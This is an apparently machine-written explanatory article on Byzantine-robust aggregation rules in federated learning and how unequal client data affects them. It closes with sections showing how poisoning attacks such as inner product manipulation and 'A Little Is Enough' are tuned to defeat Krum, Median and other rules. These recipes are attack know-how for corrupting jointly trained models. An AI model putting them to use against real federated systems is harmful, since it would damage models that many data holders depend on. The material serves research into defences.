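# How data distribution changes the results of Byzantine-robust aggregation under FedSGD and FedAvg

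## Federated training, Byzantine clients and unequal data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. A server keeps the shared model and sends it to the clients, which may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, where the data are often private and uploads are slow.

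The server cannot inspect the data behind an update. A client with a faulty connection or under an attacker's control may send anything. Researchers call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. Since 2017 they have proposed robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average of the updates with a calculation that a minority of Byzantine clients should not be able to ruin.

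How well these rules work depends heavily on the data. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compares eight of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of the rules, Median, takes the middle value of each coordinate of the updates. With Median and no attackers, the model classified 78.78% of the test images correctly when the clients held similar data, but only 10.00%, the same as guessing, when they held very different data.

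### One round of FedSGD and one of FedAvg

Write w for the model's parameters, K for the number of clients and M for the number of Byzantine clients among them. Fₖ(w) is the model's average loss on the data of client k, and training tries to minimise F(w), the average of these K losses. Li and colleagues used two training algorithms, which differ in how much work a client does before it reports. A round of FedSGD goes as follows:

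1. The server sends w to every client.
2. Client k draws a mini-batch ξₖ, a small random sample of its own data, and computes one gradient: Δₖ = ∇Fₖ(w; ξₖ).
3. The client sends Δₖ to the server.
4. The server applies its aggregation rule, Δ = AGG(Δ₁, …, Δ_K), and takes one step against the result: w ← w − ηΔ, where η is the learning rate.

In FedAvg the client takes many steps by itself:

1. The server sends w to every client, and client k makes a local copy wₖ.
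2. The client repeats the step wₖ ← wₖ − η∇Fₖ(wₖ; ξₖ), each time with a fresh mini-batch. Li and colleagues set the number of repetitions at 50.
3. The client sends the total change in its weights, Δₖ = wₖ − w.
4. The server adds the combined change to the model: w ← w + AGG(Δ₁, …, Δ_K).

The last line has a plus sign because the change in weights already includes the minus sign and the learning rate. If a FedAvg client took only one local step, it would send −η times its gradient, and plain averaging would give the same new model as in FedSGD. From the second step on, the client computes its gradients at its own wₖ, which has moved away from the model all clients started from.

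Local steps reduce communication. With similar data on every client, McMahan and colleagues needed 3,750 rounds with FedSGD and 280 with FedAvg to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their versions of the algorithms, which differ somewhat from those above, the FedSGD client computes the gradient over all of its data, the server gives more weight to clients with more data, and only a random fraction of the clients takes part in each round. Li and colleagues weighted all clients equally and included all of them in every round, because the robust rules assume that Byzantine clients send fewer than half of the updates in a round, and a random draw could break that assumption.

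The name FedAvg can mislead. It refers to the training algorithm with its local steps, and the server may run it with any aggregation rule, Median included. The plain average of the updates, as a rule, goes by the name Mean:

Mean(Δ₁, …, Δ_K) = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) / K

### Mean and its breakdown point

Suppose five clients each send the server a single number. Four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which add up to 4. The fifth is Byzantine. To make Mean return −10, it sends −54, since (4 − 54)/5 = −10. To make Mean return 1,000, it would send 4,996. Median returns 1.0 in either case.

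To make the average equal any target U, the Byzantine client sends K·U minus the sum of the other updates. Updates are vectors, so it does this in every coordinate. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that one Byzantine client can make any weighted sum of the updates equal any vector it chooses, provided every weight is nonzero. Reweighting the average therefore does not help unless the server knows which client to give zero weight. Their proof assumes the attacker knows all the honest updates. An attacker without that knowledge cannot hit an exact target, but can still pull the average far from the honest updates by sending a large enough vector.

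Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs that an adversary must control to push the output arbitrarily far. For Mean it is 1/K, the lowest possible value. With 20 clients that is 5%, and adding clients makes it smaller. No rule can have a breakdown point above one half, because if half of the updates agree on one value and half on another, there is no way to tell from the updates alone which half is honest.

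### What it means for clients to hold unequal data

Clients are independent and identically distributed (IID) when all their data come from the same distribution. Experimenters achieve this by shuffling a dataset and dividing it among clients at random. The loss on client k's data, Fₖ, then equals the overall loss, F, in expectation, so each client holds a small, noisy sample of the whole. When the distributions differ, the data are non-IID, and Fₖ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to F, as McMahan and colleagues put it.

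Real clients collect their own data, and they can differ in several ways. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives an example of each:

- Class shares differ. Kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia or from zoos and hardly anywhere else.
- Features differ. Two people write the same words with a different slant and stroke width.
- The same class looks different from place to place, as parked cars do where it snows.
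- The same input carries different labels, because people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence.
- The amount of data differs, sometimes vastly.

Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, surveyed 235 papers and found that differences in class shares were by far the most studied form of unequal data. Most datasets have no natural division among clients, so researchers split them artificially. McMahan and colleagues, for example, sorted the MNIST images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients saw only two digits. There is no agreed standard for such splits, and Jimenez and colleagues point out that this makes results hard to compare or repeat.

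The Dirichlet partition is the most common choice, used in 27% of the surveyed papers. A Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that add up to one. A parameter alpha sets how even the shares tend to be, from nearly equal when alpha is large to a few shares taking almost everything when it is small. Li and colleagues drew a separate set of shares for each class. For the cat images, for example, they drew 20 shares, one for each client, and divided the images accordingly. They used alpha = 0.1 throughout.

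An alpha of 0.1 divides the classes very unevenly. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images per class, so an even split over 20 clients would give each client 250 cat images. With alpha = 0.1, on average, about three of the 20 clients would receive more than 500 cat images each and about 14 would receive fewer than 50, including about nine that would receive none. The clients with most of the cat images will usually not be the ones with most of the ship images. In the split that Li and colleagues plotted, every client lacked some classes entirely.

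When the shares are drawn class by class, a client may get large shares of several classes or of none, so clients end up with very different amounts of data. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019), which used the scheme early on with alpha = 0.5, states this explicitly. Li and colleagues say they assume clients of equal size, but the split they describe does not produce them. Their non-IID results therefore probably reflect some inequality in the amount of data as well as in the classes.

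*Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) avoided the problem by drawing a mix of the ten classes for each client instead of dividing each class among the clients. Each of the 100 clients received exactly 500 images. As alpha approaches zero, each client holds a single class, and as alpha grows without limit, all clients hold the same mix. Equal values of alpha in two papers need not describe equally skewed data, because Hsu and colleagues divide alpha among the ten classes. Their alpha = 1 corresponds to a parameter of 0.1 per class, the value that the other scheme assigns directly to each client.

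### Sampling variance and heterogeneity

Honest clients' updates differ from one another because each client samples a mini-batch and because the clients hold different data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use a separate quantity for each effect. Let gₖ be the mini-batch gradient of an honest client k, ∇Fₖ the gradient over all of that client's data, and ∇F the average of these full gradients over the honest clients.

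- Sampling variance, σ², bounds the expected value of ‖gₖ − ∇Fₖ‖². It comes from the luck of the draw within one client.
- Heterogeneity, ζ², bounds the average over honest clients of ‖∇Fₖ − ∇F‖². It comes from differences between the clients' data.

The sampling error averages to zero, so the expected squared distance of an honest gradient from ∇F is at most σ² + ζ².

A larger mini-batch reduces σ² but does not change the heterogeneity, ζ². Averaging over a batch of size b divides the typical sampling error by √b, as Blanchard and colleagues note. For example, if two honest clients have full gradients of 4 and −2 in one coordinate, their average is 1, each lies 3 away from it, and ζ² is 9. If the gradient of a single example has a root-mean-square error of 8 relative to its client's full gradient, a batch of 64 reduces that error to 1, so σ² is 1. A batch of 256 reduces σ² to 0.25. ζ² stays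 at 9 for both batch sizes, and would even if both clients used all their examples.

Li and colleagues came close to isolating σ² by raising the batch size on IID CIFAR-10 from 64 to 2,500. Each client then used its whole dataset in every round, which eliminated the sampling variance. A little heterogeneity remained because each client held a different random set of images. Under the one attack they tested, most of the rules performed better as the batch grew, but only one reached an acceptable accuracy. For data split by class, Karimireddy and colleagues report that a bigger batch does not make the clients' gradients more similar or remove the large drop in performance.

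### What "robust" means, and what a clean run measures

In theoretical work, robustness is a statement about distances within a single round. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a robustness coefficient κ. It is the worst case, over all possible updates and all possible choices of which K − M clients are honest, of the ratio

‖AGG(Δ₁, …, Δ_K) − honest average‖² / spread of the honest updates

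where the spread is the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. A rule is robust if κ is finite. For Mean with even one Byzantine client it is infinite. They show that it can be finite only when M is less than K/2, and that it is never below M/(K − 2M). With 20 clients of which five are Byzantine, the floor is 5/10. In the worst case, then, even the best conceivable rule misses the honest average by a squared distance of half the honest spread.

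The error that the definition permits grows with the spread of the honest updates, and that spread stays large on non-IID data. A rule can therefore satisfy the definition and still return a vector far from the honest average.

Experimenters mostly measure something more practical, the finished model's accuracy on test images when some clients attack throughout training. Li and colleagues made five of their 20 clients Byzantine by default and reported test accuracy for each rule under each attack. Accuracy is a coarse measure because it depends only on whether the model's top-ranked class is correct. In one of their runs on non-IID MNIST, with 15% of the clients attacking, accuracy stayed at 92% while the loss rose to 100,000, the cap they had set for their plots.

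Accuracy under attack also combines the damage done by the attacker with the damage done by the aggregation rule. A clean run, in which every client is honest, separates the two. Mean needs a clean run on the same split too, because unequal data make training harder under any rule. Hsu and colleagues got only 30.1% on CIFAR-10 from ordinary FedAvg in their most skewed setting, before a change to the server's update step raised it to 76.9%. Comparing the clean runs of Mean and a robust rule on the same split shows how much accuracy the robust rule loses when there is no attack.

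A Byzantine-robust rule can exclude honest updates even when no client is Byzantine. Several rules require a setting for the number of Byzantine clients to defend against, the assumed M, and the server cannot know that the true number is zero. A rule that always discards five updates out of 20 will then discard five honest ones. If the clients are IID, the other 15 carry nearly the same information, but under a split like the one with alpha = 0.1, the five may include the clients that hold most of the images of some class. When Blanchard and colleagues introduced their rule in 2017, they listed biases in how data are distributed among the participants as one practical cause of Byzantine failure, which puts an honest client with unusual data in the same category as a broken one.

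## The robust aggregation rules and the data they assume, 2017–2023

The eight robust rules that Li and colleagues compared each take K updates and return one vector. They differ in how they treat an update that lies far from the others. Five small updates, with two coordinates each, show the difference:

- Client 1 sends (1, 3).
- Client 2 sends (2, 2).
- Client 3 sends (4, 1).
- Client 4 sends (9, 6).
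- Client 5 sends (14, −32).

Client 5 is Byzantine. The other four clients are honest and their updates average (4, 3), so a good rule would return a result close to that. Client 4 holds different data from the other three honest clients, so its update is some distance from theirs. The mean of all five updates is (6, −4), which has the wrong sign in the second coordinate.

### Choosing one update: Krum

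Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, returns one client's update unchanged. A simpler rule of this kind would pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two attackers can defeat it together. One sends an enormous vector, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The simpler rule picks the average because it minimises the sum of squared distances.

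Krum leaves distant updates out of the sum. The score of client k's update is

s(k) = sum of ‖Δₖ − Δⱼ‖² over the K − M − 2 updates Δⱼ nearest to Δₖ

where M is the assumed M, and Krum returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, with an assumed M of 1, each score covers two neighbours. Client 2's update lies at squared distances of 2 and 5 from those of clients 1 and 3, so its score is 7. The scores of clients 1, 3, 4 and 5 are 15, 18, 115 and 2,489. Krum returns (2, 2).

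The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues proved requires 2M + 2 < K, which allows at most eight Byzantine clients among 20. The honest gradients must be independent draws from one distribution, with the true gradient ∇F as its mean. Their spread must also be small relative to the gradient:

c·σ < ‖∇F‖, with c² = 2·(K − M + [M(K − M − 2) + M²(K − M − 1)] / (K − 2M − 2))

Here σ is the square root of the sampling variance. Under these conditions, Krum's expected output is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, so a small enough step opposite to Krum's output reduces the loss on average.

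For K = 20 and M = 5, c is about 11.6, so the typical sampling error must stay below 9% of the gradient's length. If the gradient has length 1 and the gradient of a single example has a root-mean-square error of 8, a client needs batches of about 8,600 examples, but in Li and colleagues' IID split of CIFAR-10 it holds only 2,500. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the sampling error may not shrink. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

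The condition does not include heterogeneity, ζ², because the proof assumes it is zero. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later proved a bound that holds for any set of honest updates, IID or not. It analyses a slight variant of Krum that leaves out the M furthest updates instead of M + 1, and shows that the robustness coefficient κ, the worst-case ratio of squared error to honest spread, is at most 6·(1 + M/(K − 2M)). With 20 clients and five attackers, this bound is 9, while no rule can achieve a κ below 0.5. Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened the bounds for Krum and proved one for MultiKrum, an extension that averages several selected updates.

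### Finding a middle point: GeoMed, AutoGM and Median

The geometric median, GeoMed, is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. Some papers call it RFA, for robust federated averaging.

GeoMed = the z that minimises ‖z − Δ₁‖ + … + ‖z − Δ_K‖

If the distances were squared, the minimiser would be Mean. Because they are not, an outlier's distance from z matters much less. If client 5 moved its update ten times farther from z along the same line, z would not change. GeoMed has no closed-form formula, so the server approximates it iteratively. For the five updates, GeoMed is about (3.8, 1.2), close to client 3's update.

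Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, give a bound that holds for any data. If three quarters of the updates lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median (GeoMed) of all the updates lies within 3r of that point. With large batches of IID data, r is small, but on non-IID data it can be large.

Their guarantee for training as a whole also requires that the data be IID, that the expected loss be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks), and that very large gradients be exponentially rare. They list unevenly distributed training data as a challenge for future work. In their algorithm, the server divides the clients into equal groups and averages the updates within each group before taking the geometric median of the averages. One group gives Mean, and K groups give GeoMed.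 Choosing the number of groups requires knowing M, because there must be more than 2M groups. With 20 clients and five attackers, the only equal division that satisfies this is 20 groups of one client, which is plain GeoMed.

A condition like Krum's, without the convexity, comes from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. They also assume that honest gradients come from one distribution, and they require c·σ < ‖∇F‖ with

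c = 2(K − M)/(K − 2M) · √(K − M)

For 20 clients and five attackers, this c is again about 11.6, so GeoMed's guarantee requires almost the same accuracy from the honest gradients as Krum's.

AutoGM, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives each client a weight pₖ and chooses the weights together with the point z. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The rule minimises

p₁‖z − Δ₁‖ + … + p_K‖z − Δ_K‖ + (λ/2)·(p₁² + … + p_K²)

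The distances shift all the weight towards nearby updates, the last term shifts the weights towards equality, and λ sets the balance. When λ is very large, the weights are equal and AutoGM is the same as GeoMed. When λ is smaller, distant updates get no weight. With λ = 40, the weights in the example are about 0.29, 0.32, 0.27, 0.12 and 0, and the result is (2, 2), the update that Krum picked. The evidence for AutoGM is empirical, and there is no proof that it is robust.

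Median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. In the example, the sorted first coordinates are 1, 2, 4, 9 and 14, and the sorted second coordinates are −32, 1, 2, 3 and 6. Median therefore returns (4, 2), a vector that no client sent. The server does not need to know M, as long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine.

The guarantee for Median comes from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. It assumes IID data and gradients with bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness, which they define for each coordinate X of a single example's gradient as

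E|X − E[X]|³ / Var(X)^(3/2)

Skewness matters because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean, and training needs the mean. When each client averages its gradient over n examples, the distribution becomes more symmetrical and the gap narrows. For strongly convex losses, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the trained model is at most

(M/K)/√n + 1/√(nK) + 1/n

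The 1/n term comes from the skewness. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms, so Median is close to optimal when each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

This result has a precondition that is easy to overlook. With d for the number of model parameters and S for the bound on the skewness, it is roughly

M/K + √(d·log(…)/(K − M)) + 0.47·S/√n < 1/2

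where the logarithm grows with the total number of examples. With 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, a network with a few thousand parameters makes the square root far larger than 1/2. The theorem therefore does not cover experiments like those of Li and colleagues, even on IID data. Xie and colleagues prove a different condition for Median that does not have this limit. It has the same form as the one for GeoMed, but with c = √(K − M), or about 3.9 for 20 clients and five attackers.

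Krum, GeoMed and Median are all designed to find where updates are concentrated. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) calls such rules "middle-seekers" and shows that they can fail even when every client is honest.

### Trimming, then averaging: TrimmedMean

TrimmedMean also works coordinate by coordinate. It sorts the K values, discards the largest and smallest fraction β, and averages the rest:

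TrimmedMean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)·K)

Protecting against M attackers requires β to be at least M/K. With an assumed M of 1, the rule discards one value at each end. In the first coordinate of the example, it discards 1 and 14 and averages 2, 4 and 9. In the second, it discards −32 and 6 and averages 1, 2 and 3, so the result is (5, 2). In each coordinate, the rule discards one honest value along with the Byzantine one. In the second, the honest value it discards comes from client 4, whose data are unusual. With 20 clients and an assumed M of 5, the rule averages ten of the 20 values in each coordinate.

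Yin and colleagues need a stronger assumption here than for Median. Each coordinate of the gradient must be sub-exponential, meaning that the probability of very large values falls at least exponentially. All the moments of the gradient are then finite, whereas the condition for Median involves only the third. In return the error bound has no 1/n term:

β/√n + 1/√(nK)

This bound depends on the fraction that the server trims, not the true number of attackers. Trimming for more attackers than are present therefore weakens the guarantee.

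*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls the assumptions on skewness and tails strong. If the gradients have bounded covariance only, the error of Median and TrimmedMean can be larger than that of the best robust estimators by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

The original experiments matched the assumption of IID data. Yin and colleagues divided the MNIST training images among the clients at random. In one test, 5% of the clients were Byzantine and computed their gradients after replacing each digit label y with 9 − y. Test accuracy with Mean fell from 88.0% without attackers to 76.8%, while it was 87.2% with Median under the same attack.

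The training guarantees for Krum, GeoMed, Median and TrimmedMean all apply to clients that send gradients, as in FedSGD. In FedAvg, the expected update is generally not a multiple of the gradient at the shared model.

### Clipping, then averaging: CC

Centered clipping, CC, keeps every update but limits how far each can move the result. Karimireddy and colleagues start from a centre v, normally the aggregate from the previous round, and repeat the following step L times:

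v ← v + (1/K) · sum over k of (Δₖ − v)·min(1, τ/‖Δₖ − v‖)

The rule counts an update in full if it lies within distance τ of the centre v. If an update is farther away, the rule shortens its difference from v to length τ, so no client can move v by more than τ/K in one step.

Suppose the previous aggregate in the example was (5, 3) and τ is 5. All four honest updates are within 5 of that aggregate, with client 4's exactly 5 away, so clipping leaves them unchanged. Client 5's update is 36 away, and clipping reduces that distance to 5. One step then gives about (4.4, 2.0). If τ were 100, nothing would be clipped and the step would return Mean, (6, −4). If τ were 0.1, the result would barely differ from the previous aggregate.

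The guarantee assumes that the honest updates are IID and that the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most ρ². It makes no assumption about skewness or higher moments. The Byzantine fraction may be at most 0.1. After L steps, the expected squared distance between v and the honest average is then at most

3·(9.7·M/K)^L · D₀ + 4000·(M/K)·ρ²

where D₀ is the expected squared distance at the start. At a Byzantine fraction of 0.1 the bracket is 0.97, so the first term shrinks slowly with each step. Li and colleagues give the limit as 0.15, but there the bracket would be 1.46 and the first term would grow. Their default Byzantine fraction, 0.25, is outside either limit. The factor of 4,000 is also very loose, and Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to reduce it.

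A good result in one round does not guarantee convergence. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that attackers can hide small pushes within the sampling noise, and that these pushes add up over many rounds under any rule that does not track individual clients over time. They therefore have each client send its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which reduces the honest clients' variance and exposes a persistent push. Their convergence proof for CC depends on momentum. In Li and colleagues' FedSGD and FedAvg algorithms, clients send their updates without it.

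### Clustering, then averaging: Clustering and ClippedClustering

Clustering compares the directions of the updates and ignores their lengths. The distance between two updates is one minus their cosine similarity:

1 − ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ / (‖Δᵢ‖·‖Δⱼ‖)

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The rule starts with each update in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members until two remain. It returns the plain average of the larger group.

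In the example, client 5's update points in a very different direction from the others, so clustering puts it in a group by itself. Clustering then averages the four honest updates and returns exactly (4, 3). Client 4's update is long, but it stays with the honest group because it points in much the same direction as client 2's.

Ignoring length also makes the rule vulnerable to oversized updates. Suppose client 5 sends (90, 60), ten times client 4's update. The two updates point in the same direction, so Clustering merges them immediately, then adds those of clients 2 and 3. It discards the update from client 1, which is honest but alone in the smaller group, and returns about (26, 17). The rule always forms two groups, so it discards at least one client's update in every round, even without an attacker.

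Li and colleagues introduced ClippedClustering to limit the damage from long updates. Before clustering, the server shortens every update whose norm, or length, exceeds a threshold τ:

Δₖ ← Δₖ·min(1, τ/‖Δₖ‖)

The threshold is the median of the norms of all updates received so far. If the example is the first round, the five norms are about 3.2, 2.8, 4.1, 10.8 and 34.9, and the threshold is 4.1. Clipping keeps each update's direction, so the groups stay the same, but it shrinks client 4's update to about (3.4, 2.3). The average of the four honest clients' updates becomes (2.6, 2.1). In the variant where client 5 sends (90, 60), the result is (3.2, 1.9) instead of (26, 17).

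Both results depend on shortening client 4's honest update to less than half its length. CC clips an update based on its distance from a moving centre, whereas ClippedClustering clips based on the update's length, so it keeps shortening the updates of any client that consistently sends long ones.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot control the threshold while most clients are honest, but attackers can still influence it. If five of 20 clients send enormous updates in every round, they raise the median of all past norms to the 67th percentile of the honest norms, but cannot raise it further.

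Clustering has no theoretical guarantee of robustness, so its original proposal gives no condition on variance, skewness or the Byzantine fraction that an experiment could check. ClippedClustering has no guarantee either, and Li and colleagues leave the analysis to future work. Both rules rely on honest updates pointing in similar enough directions to form the larger group.

### The settings the server must choose

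The table lists what the server must supply for each rule, along with the results of the worked example.

| Rule | Settings | Result for the five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | (6, −4) |
| Krum | Assumed M, which fixes the number of neighbours at K − M − 2 | (2, 2) |
| GeoMed | None, apart from the precision of the approximation | (3.8, 1.2) |
| AutoGM | λ | (2, 2) |
| Median | None | (4, 2) |
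| TrimmedMean | Assumed M, which fixes β | (5, 2) |
| CC | Radius τ, number of steps L, starting point | (4.4, 2.0) |
| Clustering | None; the number of groups is always two | (4, 3) |
| ClippedClustering | None; past norms determine τ | (2.6, 2.1) |

The results in the last column illustrate how the rules work but do not rank them, because a different fifth update would change the order, as (90, 60) does for Clustering.

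When the assumed M is zero, TrimmedMean discards nothing and becomes Mean, but Krum still returns a single client's update. Krum's score then covers K − 2 neighbours, which is every other update except the furthest. In the example, the scores of clients 1, 2 and 3 become 88, 72 and 68, so Krum switches from client 2's update to client 3's and returns (4, 1). Whatever the assumed M, Krum uses the other updates only to measure distances, so it ignores their content even when every client is correctly assumed to be honest.

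Li and colleagues report identical accuracies for Mean and TrimmedMean, to two decimals, in all four of their clean MNIST settings, and the two differ by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. This is probably because they set the assumed M to zero when there were no attackers. With an assumed M of 5, TrimmedMean would have discarded half the values in every coordinate in the same runs.

Karimireddy and colleagues varied CC's radius τ from 0.1 to 1,000 and L from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, with five attackers among 25 clients. Accuracy changed little, and they chose L = 1 as the default. In their theory, however, the radius should match the spread of the updates, which depends on the dataset, the batch size and the number of local steps. In Li and colleagues' FedSGD runs on IID MNIST, CC and Mean have the same accuracy, to within 0.01 points, in the clean run and under four of the six attack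 settings. A radius too large to clip most updates would produce this result.

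## The attacks used in the comparisons

Li and colleagues tested every rule against five attacks, one of them at two strengths. The attacks differ in what a Byzantine client sends and in how much the attacker must know about the honest clients. In the table, h is the average of the honest updates in a round, and s is their standard deviation in each coordinate.

| Attack | What a Byzantine client sends | What the attacker must know |
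|---|---|---|
| Noise | Its own update plus random Gaussian noise | Nothing about other clients |
| Sign flipping (SF) | An update computed with the sign of the gradient reversed | Nothing about other clients |
| Label flipping (LF) | A correctly computed update from wrongly labelled data | Nothing about other clients |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | −ε·h | The honest average |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | h + z·s | The honest average and standard deviations, or estimates of them |

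In IPM and ALIE, all the Byzantine clients send the same vector. Researchers usually assume the attacker is omniscient, meaning it can read every honest update before choosing that vector. Few real attackers would know this much, but an aggregation rule that withstands an omniscient attacker should also withstand a weaker one using the same method.

### Noise, sign flipping and label flipping

Li and colleagues drew the noise with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 in each coordinate. This noise adds up over a model's many coordinates. With 100,000 parameters, the noise vector is about √(0.11 × 100,000) ≈ 105 long, usually far longer than an honest gradient. The nonzero mean also pushes every weight in the same direction in every round. With five of 20 clients attacking, it moves the output of Mean by 0.025 in each coordinate.

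In an SF attack under FedSGD, the client sends the negative of its gradient. Under FedAvg, it flips the gradient's sign at each local step. Flipping doesn't change a gradient's length, so a rule cannot detect it by length. If the data are IID, the five flipped gradients cancel five of the 15 honest ones on average, which makes the output of Mean half as long as it would be without the attack. On non-IID data, a Byzantine client reverses the gradient of its own unusual data. If the Byzantine clients hold most of the images of one class, the attack mainly affects that class.

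LF requires the least access, because the attacker changes only the training labels. With L classes, label l becomes L − 1 − l. Yin and colleagues used this swap on the ten digits in their original tests of Median. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) suggests that this test was too easy. Gradients from flipped labels probably fall on both sides of the honest ones in each coordinate, whereas an effective attack on Median puts all its values on one side.

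### Inner product manipulation

The guarantees for robust rules mostly limit the distance between the rule's output and the honest average. Xie and colleagues object that gradient descent depends on direction. For a small step to reduce the loss, the inner product of the true gradient and the rule's output must be positive:

⟨∇F(w), AGG(Δ₁, …, Δ_K)⟩ > 0

Near a minimum the gradient is short, so a vector within the permitted distance of it can point the opposite way. IPM aims for this outcome by having every Byzantine client send −ε·h. The effect on Mean is simple to calculate:

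Mean = [(K − M)·h − M·ε·h] / K = [1 − (M/K)·(1 + ε)]·h

With 20 clients and five attackers, this is (0.75 − 0.25ε)·h. Li and colleagues used ε = 0.5 and ε = 100.

- At ε = 0.5, Mean returns 0.625·h. The direction is right and the step is 37.5% too short.
- At ε = 3, Mean returns zero. In general the sign changes at ε = K/M − 1.
- At ε = 100, Mean returns −24.25·h, a huge step in the wrong direction.

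Krum can do worse than Mean under the small version of the attack. Xie and colleagues give an example in which nine clients each send one number. The six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217. The other three send −0.1, so ε is about 0.46. With an assumed M of 3, Krum scores each number by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and returns the number with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of each −0.1 are the other two copies of −0.1, plus 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304. Krum therefore returns −0.1, which has the wrong sign, while Mean would return 0.11.

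The same thing can happen with 20 clients. Krum then counts 13 neighbours, and four of each Byzantine update's neighbours are copies of it. Suppose the honest updates are equally far from one another and each lies at distance r from h, in a direction perpendicular to h. Independent noise produces roughly this arrangement in a model with many parameters. With ε = 0.5, Krum picks the attackers' vector once r is slightly more than the length of h. With ε = 100, r would have to be about 70 times the length of h. Krum therefore seldom picks the attackers' vector when ε = 100, but does so with ε = 0.5 whenever the honest updates are noisy enough.

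Median is vulnerable for a different reason. In a coordinate where the honest updates have mean 1 and standard deviation 10, the five attackers send −0.5 at ε = 0.5. If the honest values are normally distributed, about 44% of them (six or seven of the 15) lie below −0.5. The attackers' values then occupy the middle of the sorted list, so Median returns −0.5, while Mean returns 0.625.

Raising ε to 100 makes the result worse for Median as well. All five attackers' values are now below the honest ones, so Median returns the midpoint between the fifth and sixth smallest honest values, about −3.3, while Mean returns −24.25. The spread of the honest values limits Median's error, but Mean's keeps growing as the attackers' values move further out.

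In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, Xie and colleagues found that Krum, facing 11 attackers, failed at small values of ε and even at ε = 1, but withstood the attack when ε was large enough. With 12 attackers, median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. Blanchard and colleagues did not find Krum's weakness at small ε because they had tested it against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which corresponds to a large ε.

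### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, look for the largest shift that still passes as ordinary variation. They assume the honest values in each coordinate are normally distributed. The attackers send a value z standard deviations from the honest average. They choose z so that they form a majority together with the honest clients whose values lie even farther out, which places the attackers' value at the median.

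A majority of 20 clients is 11, so five attackers need six honest clients beyond them. The other nine of the 15 honest clients may lie on the near side. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the calculation is

s* = ⌊K/2 + 1⌋ − M = 11 − 5 = 6

Φ(z) = (K − M − s*)/(K − M) = 9/15 = 0.60, so z ≈ 0.25

This formula is a referee's restatement from NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019). The version that Baruch and colleagues posted in February 2019 divides by the total number of clients instead, so Φ(z) = (K − s*)/K = 14/20 = 0.70 and z ≈ 0.52. The referee's version fits the reasoning better, because the six clients beyond the attackers must come from the 15 honest ones. Li and colleagues say only that z is between 0 and 1, which includes both values.

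At z = 0.25, nine honest values typically lie below the attackers' five values, and six lie above them. The tenth and eleventh values in sorted order both come from attackers, so Median moves by 0.25 standard deviations. TrimmedMean with an assumed M of 5 averages the sixth to fifteenth values, five of which come from attackers, and moves by about 0.13. Mean moves by 0.25 × 5/20, or about 0.06. At z = 0.52, the attackers' values lie just beyond the middle of the list, and Median moves by about 0.43.

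Published tests often use a much larger shift z than the formula gives for 20 clients. Baruch and colleagues used z = 1.5 on MNIST and z = 1 on CIFAR-10, with 51 clients. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) also sets z to 1. Accuracies reported under ALIE in two papers may therefore come from attacks of very different strength.

In Baruch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, about 20% of the clients were Byzantine. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value with Mean, 45% with a variant of TrimmedMean and 66% with Krum. Mean did best because it averaged the attackers' shift over all the clients, while Krum often returned the attackers' vector unchanged. Baruch and colleagues still do not recommend Mean because it is vulnerable to very large updates.

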